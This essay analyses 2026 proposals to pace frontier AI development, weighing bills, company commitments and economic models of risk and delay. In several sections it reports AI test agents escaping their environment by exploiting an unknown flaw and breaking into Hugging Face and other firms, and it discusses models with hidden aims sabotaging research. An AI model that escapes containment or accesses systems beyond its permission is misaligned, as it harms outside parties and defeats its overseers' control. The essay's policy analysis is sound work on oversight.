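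Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it describes as an experiment and a first small step. Amodei says the wait may grow longer. The company decides which of its models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Evaluators with inside access might notice a breach, but the commitment is voluntary and Anthropic would face no legal penalty for breaking it. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then.

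### The California bills

Senator Josh Becker announced a California bill on 4 December 2026 (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). He introduced it on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session, with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that a company may use for recursive self-improvement and impose a waiting period before a company's new model could help train other models. The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter and could change either.

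Companies would do the first measurements themselves. Each month they would publish how much computing power they had used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Becker said the bill would cover the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. Becker also said that nobody yet knows what the evaluations will cost.

A second report, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), makes the limits sound more conditional. In this account, the emergency office could act only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or its developers' control. It could then limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate research, make companies devote a set percentage of their computing power to reducing risk, or delay the internal use of new models. Unlike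 a standing limit, which applies until someone lifts it, a conditional limit requires officials to recognise the danger first. Neither report mentions a specific penalty for a company that breaks the limits.

A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement also lets the total used for it grow. If the cap is 10 percent, a company with a million chips may use 100,000 of them on self-improvement, and once it has two million it may use 200,000. The emergency office could lower the percentage at the quarterly reviews, but it would have to do so repeatedly just to keep the total from growing.

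Another Californian senator, Jerry McNerney, has introduced a rival bill that would temporarily stop the development of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package also includes safety standards and plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency. All these bills are at the very start of the legislative process.

### The federal SAFE AI Act

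Three members of the US House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could keep or pass stronger laws. Of the proposals that include a speed limit, this one is the clearest about the consequences of a violation.

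*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft that followed. Under the draft, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would place evaluators inside AI companies and could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Unlike Amodei's plan, the draft lets the regulator decide what form the speed limit takes. Developers would also be liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties.

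On 4 December the SAFE AI Act was still a draft, and its sponsors were asking for comments. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI agents like those involved in the July break-in at another company might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the timing, most of the Act's measures would start too late to address that danger.

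Two other federal bills would regulate frontier models without directly limiting the pace of development. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A company barred from releasing a model could still use it internally to build the next one, so a rule on releases alone would do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

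### Four designs from the AI Futures Project

The most detailed designs come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. The group published them in August, a week after the staff letter, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It called them tentative and had spent "the better part of a week" on them.

| Design | What a company would have to do | Who would check |
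|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all its computing power to serve customers | Several methods would work, since the rule is simple |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Spend at least 70 percent on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research | Outside auditors with extensive access |
| Older models only | Automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Auditors who can tell when a model is doing AI research |
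| Maximum risk | Keep the estimated risk below a set level | Independent risk assessors |

The first design is a stopgap until one of the others is ready. Under the second, the two minimum shares leave 5 percent of computing power for everything else, including training more capable models. Companies might relabel that training as safety research, so Lifland and colleagues would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Companies would have little reason to use that share to improve their models if competitors could read the results the same day. Auditors would also not have to decide which research counts as safety research. The government would measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares if models were still improving too fast.

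The third design is a longer version of Amodei's wait. Nine months is at least three times the period he wants in law and almost twenty times the one Anthropic has adopted. Lifland and colleagues argue that, besides slowing progress, the rule would delay the point at which a model with secret aims of its own could sabotage research or build those aims into its successor.

They consider the fourth design the best in principle, because it limits the danger itself and lets companies go faster when they can show that it is safe. Their example of a ceiling is a 1 percent risk per month of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. But a company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate such risks, and they concede that a subjective assessment gives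 an incompetent or malicious government more room to do harm.

Measurement is a problem for the other designs too. The group suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and keeping some of the tests private so that companies cannot train for them. One commenter quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* supports the idea of a limit but has "no idea" how anyone would measure the speed.

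### Why supporters want to slow down

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough that researchers can learn from their failures how to make the next ones safe. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

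There is some evidence that a delay can be useful. Anthropic says that postponing its next model let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The figure is self-reported and does not show how serious the problems were. It might equally mean that the company had been moving too fast before.

Supporters also argue that no company can slow down alone. If one company waits 90 days and its competitors do not, it loses customers to them and the frontier advances almost as fast as before. The employees who signed the July letter addressed it to the government for much the same reason. Companies could agree to wait, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Anthropic illustrates the problem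 of acting alone, since it has adopted a 14-day wait even though its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone.

Legislators tend to make a simpler case. Jacobs argues that no industry should regulate itself, least of all one whose models have broken out of test environments. Bonta says California has a special responsibility because the companies are based there, and he does not expect Congress to act soon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who appeared with Becker, warns that using AI to train AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers.

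### How much time a wait would buy

Even a limit that is right in principle can be too weak to achieve its purpose. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much Amodei's wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

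Both delays fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. A straight line through these two results implies that each extra day of waiting adds about two days of delay. A 90-day wait would gain six months, a six-month wait a year, and the nine months proposed by Lifland and colleagues about a year and a half. The true relationship may not be linear, and the results depend on one uncertain model of a process that nobody has observed. But they suggest that supporters who want Amodei's year or two should ask for a much longer wait than he proposes.

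Others think that no speed limit would be enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that he had been too generous and should have said 85. He thinks the driver has to stop, because a slower car would still go over the edge. He supposes that it might take six more generations of models to reach the dangerous level, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

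A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set safety rules, MeriTalk reports. It would also create a cabinet-level agency to regulate the industry. Unlike a speed limit, a ban does not require deciding how fast is safe, but someone must still decide which systems count as superintelligent, ideally before a company builds one.

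Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely if they take enough care. Häggström's comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing on the way to the canyon. If researchers use the time to find out where the edge is, slowing down is worth more than the comparison suggests, though 37 days is a short time in which to do that.

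### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that China would not slow down too. An American law binds American companies, and it would be hard to check whether Chinese laboratories had slowed down. If AI brings military and economic power, a country that holds back its own companies may hand that power to a rival that may care less about safety. President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown, and any federal bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

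The 126 days that seem too short to Häggström's side can seem long to people worried about losing the American lead over China. If Chinese laboratories were four months behind and kept up their pace, a 60-day wait would erase that lead entirely. Lifland and colleagues reply that domestic limits would slow China as well. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and could also steal American methods and models, so weaker American models would give them less to copy. This reply is good to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, but it doesn't apply to what Chinese researchers discover themselves.

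Trump's administration seems willing to check what AI companies build but not to limit their speed. It has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to accept embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement is, in effect, what the administration already does.

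Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. He has long objected to warnings like Amodei's. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of treating it as so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang argued that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open, where others can examine it. This argument against leaving safety to a few companies and their chosen auditors has some force against rules that cover only five laboratories. Members of Congress harshly criticised Huang at several hearings in the week before 4 December 2026.

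In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it is invented quickly. They argue that drastic limits based on the fear of superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In their view, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power in them, and a single failure could then affect everyone.

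They would rather make society resilient to harm from any source. For example, a model cannot detect whether the polite email it is writing will be part of a fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving defenders good AI tools would all help whether or not recursive self-improvement takes off, while a speed limit helps only if the danger comes from the pace of development.

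Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026. Their argument is mainly about how slowly people put inventions to use, so faster invention does not refute it. The harder case for their argument is a model that causes damage inside the company that made it, or escapes, before anyone has adopted it. Slow adoption would offer no protection then, though resilience would still limit the damage.

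Another critic, Howell, compares AI regulation with Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag law. The Act limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 mph on country roads and 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk in front with a red flag. Howell objects that legislators judged the new machines by the dangers they knew from horse-drawn traffic and by how the machines disturbed that traffic. On this argument, today's legislators would make the same mistake if they wrote limits for AI around dangers they already know or imagine, and would hold back a technology whose real risks and benefits are different.

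The law made some sense when Parliament passed it in 1865, because vehicles were then heavy steam engines and a bolting horse could kill people. It did more harm after the first petrol cars appeared in the 1880s, because Parliament did not raise the limit for light vehicles until 1896. The comparison therefore works best as an argument against limits that are hard to change. California's quarterly review is meant to avoid that problem, but an office that keeps adjusting a cap may never consider whether computing power is the right thing to cap.

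Supporters acknowledge that delay would also do harm. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, slowing AI down by a year would mean that many people die waiting for a cure. He accepts this harm because he thinks the danger of going faster is greater, but someone who expects the same cures and is less worried about the danger would oppose the delay.

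### Who would gain from a limit

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, and a rule that slows every company equally helps preserve their current ranking. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. When Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

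Anthropic's lobbying gave the sceptics more reason for doubt. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made dangerous models harder to block. He concludes that the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. The five principles Amodei published six weeks later go further than the draft, so either he changed his mind or the criticism had some effect.

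The company also accepted some cost by delaying its next model by at least six weeks in the month it first sold shares to the public, when investors were watching closely. Its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the November essay, but on the morning the essay appeared they were up about 8 percent, at $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors expected a 14-day wait to hurt the business.

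Nvidia sells more chips when companies race to train larger models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. A pause on training would remove a large source of demand, but a cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement would still let companies buy more chips. It would even give them a reason to, because a company with more computing power could do more self-improvement under the same cap. The companies ranked just below Becker's five fastest laboratories would gain most from his bill, because they could catch up without having to obey it.

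## Whether the reasoning about roads carries over to AI

A speed limit restricts how people use existing cars, but carmakers can still design faster ones. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on use, such as a rule that hospitals may not let a model prescribe drugs until it has passed a clinical trial. The pacing proposals of 2026 would instead limit how fast AI progresses.

Evidence from roads helps more with limits on the use of AI than with limits on its progress. A government that restricts one use knows what it is restricting and can count the harm before and after. It can also choose a different rule for each setting, as it does with speed limits of 30 km/h outside a school and 130 on a motorway. A limit on progress affects every use at once, including medical research, and applies before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do. But it also covers dangers that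 arise inside the company building a model, before the model has any users. Amodei's waiting period combines the two kinds of limit, since it would slow progress by restricting the use of a finished model for research on more capable ones.

### Harm to people outside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. They had found a previously unknown security flaw and used it to escape the test environment and reach the internet, Scientific American reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into other outside companies' systems, and OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from tests. Hugging Face had no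 part in the test and stood to gain nothing from it, so it was more like a pedestrian than another motorist.

A motorway driver bears perhaps three quarters of the cost of a crash, so she drives only slightly too fast. An AI developer would bear a far smaller share of the cost of a large disaster. In the road formula with *n* = 4, someone who bears 1 percent of the harm drives at two and a half times the speed that is best for society. There is no agreed value of *n* for AI, so this figure only illustrates how little self-interest can restrain people who bear little of the harm. Developers' small share of the harm therefore strengthens the case for a limit.

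The reasoning about roads applies less well to AI because more of the benefit can go to outsiders. A driver who speeds up keeps nearly all the time she saves, but if faster AI progress leads to a cancer drug, patients may gain far more than the developer earns. The road formula has no term for benefits to outsiders. If it included them, a company left to itself could go too slowly as well as too fast.

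Developers are also more likely than drivers to be judgement-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. At the official American VSL of $14.2 million, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1.4 trillion, which hardly any company could pay. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or collect damages. Shavell gave inability to pay as one reason for regulating in advance, and it applies more strongly to AI than to speeding. Liability still has a role in smaller incidents, including break-ins whose victims can add up their losses and claim compensation.

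### Measuring speed and learning from accidents

Police can measure a car's speed in a second, and 100 km/h is the same speed on every road. AI researchers can score models on tests or measure the computing power a company uses, but neither number has a known relationship to danger. Elvik could estimate how steeply deaths rise with speed because countries record thousands of deaths and often change their limits. A regulator who capped AI progress might never find out whether the cap was twice or half as strict as it should be. This weakens the case for limiting progress more than the case for limiting use, since an inspector can check whether a hospital is using a model.

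Accidents do reveal something about AI. After the break-in, the evaluation group METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need to establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would also depend on companies reporting what happened. Torr, an expert quoted by Scientific American, suspects that some companies have been less open than OpenAI and Hugging Face.

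*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the people who investigated the break-in, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and the signs OpenAI missed suggest that smaller incidents do come first and can be noticed. But small incidents may be a poor guide to a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. A short accident record makes any particular limit harder to justify, though it is not evidence that the danger is small.

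### Waiting while the harms become clear

Governments can experiment with speed limits because they can reverse them. New Zealand, for example, lowered limits and then raised many of them again. Any deaths in the meantime are permanent, but the next government can still change the policy. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. When a decision is hard to reverse and more information is on the way, waiting lets the decision-maker use that information, which strengthens the case for going slowly.

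In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of this problem. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is a school system that cannot get rid of AI chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.

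Let *O* and *N* be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, *g* and *h* their growth rates, and *ρ* the rate at which society discounts the future. Let *μ* be the current belief that a disaster will ever come, *λ* its yearly chance of arriving if so, *η* the chance that a sector is then stuck, and *δ* the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

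*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *h*)]

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance of being caught by a disaster this year, multiplied by what a stuck sector would lose from then on. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ* and raises *N* relative to *O*, so the sectors with the least potential for damage switch first and the others switch later.

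In the paper's numerical example, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, each causing damage of one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The formula implies that with the faster technology, the first sector should switch after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

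A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large, for two reasons. First, the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Second, when output grows almost as fast as society discounts it, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it faster.

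The result supports limits on the use of a new technology but has little bearing on limits on its progress. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate even when nobody uses it, so slowing adoption does not slow research. Society in the model also learns about harms simply because time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might reveal harms sooner, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors first.

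With these numbers, we learn slowly by waiting. After a year without a disaster, the 20 percent belief falls to about 19.2 percent, and after 60 days it has barely changed. A short wait such as Amodei's would be worth little if companies merely watched for trouble, so its value would have to come from what researchers do with the time.

### Why a tax alone falls short

Companies in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. The usual remedy is a corrective tax, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that it works if every sector has its own rate:

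tax = *μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*N*/(*ρ* − *h*)

Here *γ* is the part of the damage that the company itself would bear. In a sector where the damage to everyone exceeds the damage to the company by twice its output, the tax for the slower-growing technology in the example starts at 71 percent of output and falls to about 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster.

Taxing AI at the same rate in every sector usually fails, because it delays adoption everywhere without changing which sectors adopt first. Suppose hospitals fear lawsuits if an AI system harms patients, while social media companies can profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A uniform tax makes both wait, but the social media companies still adopt AI before the hospitals, even if their use of it does more damage. Fuel tax has the same weakness, since a litre burnt outside a school is taxed the same as one burnt on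 an empty motorway.

Their alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies in low-damage sectors use the technology freely but bars those in high-damage sectors from using it until a set date. In the model, some sandbox of this kind always improves on no regulation, and combining it with a tax works better still. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not the exact damage in each. This resembles the case for posted speed limits, which officials set by type of road because they cannot work out the right charge for every trip.

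### Testing before release

Drivers who underestimate the danger of speed respond too little to the threat of having to pay for a crash. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find the same problem with AI developers who are more optimistic than the regulator.

Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by releasing a model, and the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that the model will do $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the company should not release it. But if the company puts the chance at 1 percent, it expects to pay only $200 million and goes ahead, even if the law makes it pay for all the damage. If limited liability caps what it can owe at the $1 billion it earns, it expects to pay only $100 million even when it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

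The regulator could charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right charge depends on what the developer believes, particularly when the charge also has to produce the right amount of testing. The developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because that lowers the charge. The price fails here because the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs, whereas Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits depended on how steeply costs and benefits change.

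One proposal is for regulators to approve AI models in two steps. The regulator first either approves the AI model for full release or orders a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it either approves full release or makes the company withdraw the AI model. In the economic model behind the proposal, this gives the best outcome for society, whatever the developer believes and even if its liability is limited. Regulators already do something similar with self-driving cars, which they allow into defined areas under set conditions before deciding on wider use.

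One weakness of the proof is that it measures the best outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same policy keeps good products off the market. The model also assumes that a company can fully withdraw what it has released. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that faster adoption may be justified if people learn about the harms through use and can reverse the adoption.

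In the break-in, OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders during a test, when they had no customers. The model also fails to account for this, because it assumes that harm rises with the number of users and that a small trial therefore does little damage. A rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented the break-in and might even lead to more tests of the same kind, so the tests themselves need safety rules.

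### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Economists who study speed limits compare an hour saved with a small chance of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies the same method to the whole human race. He starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, which makes a year of life worth around $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

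Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss from continuing for another year is 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should continue. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start and society should stop immediately. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

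How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling someone's income is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, the value of consumption has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

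In a second version, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI brings | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

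With *γ* at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly justifies more risk than 10 percent growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because we are then weighing lives gained against lives lost. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk. At *γ* = 2, that is twice the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but about a third of the acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to accept it, because they expect AI to have different effects on the death rate.

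Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all future generations, so they would accept less risk. His main calculations also leave out the option that matters most for pacing, waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which extends Jones's paper, considers safety progress during a pause. A coding error affected the original results, and in the corrected version some pauses are worthwhile.

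### Deaths caused by delay

A lower speed limit delays drivers by minutes, whereas slower AI progress could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from illnesses that a superintelligence might learn to cure.

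Suppose, far too generously, that it could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for Amodei's 60-day wait would then mean about 21 million more deaths, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the wait would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. This comparison doesn't require a VSL because the harm and the benefit are both measured in lives.

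Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence stopped ageing. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it raised the remaining years only to 60, the cutoff would be 33 percent. But these figures compare building it immediately with never building it.

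When waiting is possible, the best time depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe at launch, *k* the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom's assumptions imply launching once *p* has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)

Some of the resulting waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

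| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If research achieves little, waiting buys nothing and people keep dying. If it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

Many of these waits are short because of how Bostrom models death. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. The actual rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is under 0.8 percent, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a rate between 0.8 and 0.9 percent, which allows for some ageing, the same formula lengthens the 8-month wait to about ten years. The argument that delay kills is sound, but over the next decade delay would kill only about a third as many people as the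 model implies.

A more detailed version of the model supports moving fast at first and pausing later, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so the best time to pause is after a company has built it and before it deploys it widely. In the model, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If test results are available, he would replace the fixed launch date with a rule that brings the launch forward if the system keeps passing and delays it if the system keeps failing. These results support limiting use and, in many of his scenarios, not slowing progress beforehand. But the company would have to hold a dangerous system securely during the pause, which OpenAI failed to do with much weaker agents.

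Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

### Rivals outside the law

Foreign drivers must obey local speed limits, and a country that lowers its limit does not make drivers elsewhere go faster. The objection that China would not slow down therefore weakens the case for a national limit on AI progress but not the case for a speed limit. Quartz notes that this objection, which the economist Tyler Cowen has raised, could also undermine Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slower adoption. A limit on AI use is less vulnerable to it, because a rule for hospitals protects their patients whatever Chinese laboratories do.

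The response to the break-in shows that one country's restrictions can achieve little alone. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American laboratory, but that model's safeguards against cyberattacks interfered, so the company turned to an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The open model lacked those safeguards, which helped the defender in this case, but an attacker could have downloaded it too.

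Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or from civilian laboratories to military ones. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. Speed limits don't carry this last risk, because holding a driver to 100 km/h for an hour doesn't make the car faster afterwards.

### Whether safer AI leads people to take more risk

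A programmer who trusts a model's safeguards might stop checking its work, and a company with better monitoring might release its models sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman, Guerreiro and colleagues, Jones, and Bostrom did not measure this kind of risk compensation among AI users or developers. In the closest evidence from the road, drivers offset only a small part of the benefit of driver-assistance warnings.

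Drivers may be a poor guide to how companies racing to build the best AI model will behave. These companies have more to gain from taking risks and bear less of the harm, so they could offset more of a safety rule's benefit by being less careful elsewhere. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists reactions to regulation as one of four features that should shape how governments regulate new technologies. Researchers could look for such a reaction by checking whether companies shorten their tests after adopting a new safeguard.

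A limit on AI progress restricts the risky activity itself, as a speed limit does, so it leaves less room for offsetting behaviour. But companies could still adapt. If the law imposes a wait after each new frontier model, a company might train fewer models and make each one a bigger improvement. Supporters of pacing most want to avoid such big jumps.

### Fallible humans and unprepared regulators

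In *Regulating AI*, the economist Furman argues that regulators should compare AI to humans, "not to the Almighty". He cites research in which self-driving cars crashed significantly less often than human drivers. If human drivers would kill 100 people on some set of trips and self-driving cars would kill 60, banning the cars until they are perfect would lead to 40 more deaths. Furman would even accept a machine that is somewhat worse than a person at first, because it can improve faster. He also wants regulators to count the harm from slower AI development, including cancer deaths from delayed drugs.

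This is a strong argument against excessive limits on use, where a person usually does the same job. It is harder to apply to limits on progress, because no human worker provides a benchmark for a model that might build its own successor. Furman would leave new rules to existing regulators in each field, such as the agencies for medicines and aviation, but the Hugging Face break-in began in a laboratory test that belonged to none of those fields.

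In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they impose strict limits. They want governments to hire experts, gather information from companies and create flexible legal powers, at almost any cost to the taxpayer. Their reason is that officials predict technology badly and find it hard to abandon a rule once they have adopted it. For example, the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock also share the worry about rivals abroad.

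Their advice fits the problem of measurement, since a cap on progress can do little good if nobody in government can tell how fast progress is or how dangerous it has become. But they estimate that building the capacity to measure this takes years, and accept that strict rules could be necessary if serious dangers appear first. They published the essay in April 2026, three months before the break-in. A government that now thinks it has less time than they assumed could start with a rule that needs little expertise to check, such as a fixed waiting period, and replace it once its own experts can measure the risk.
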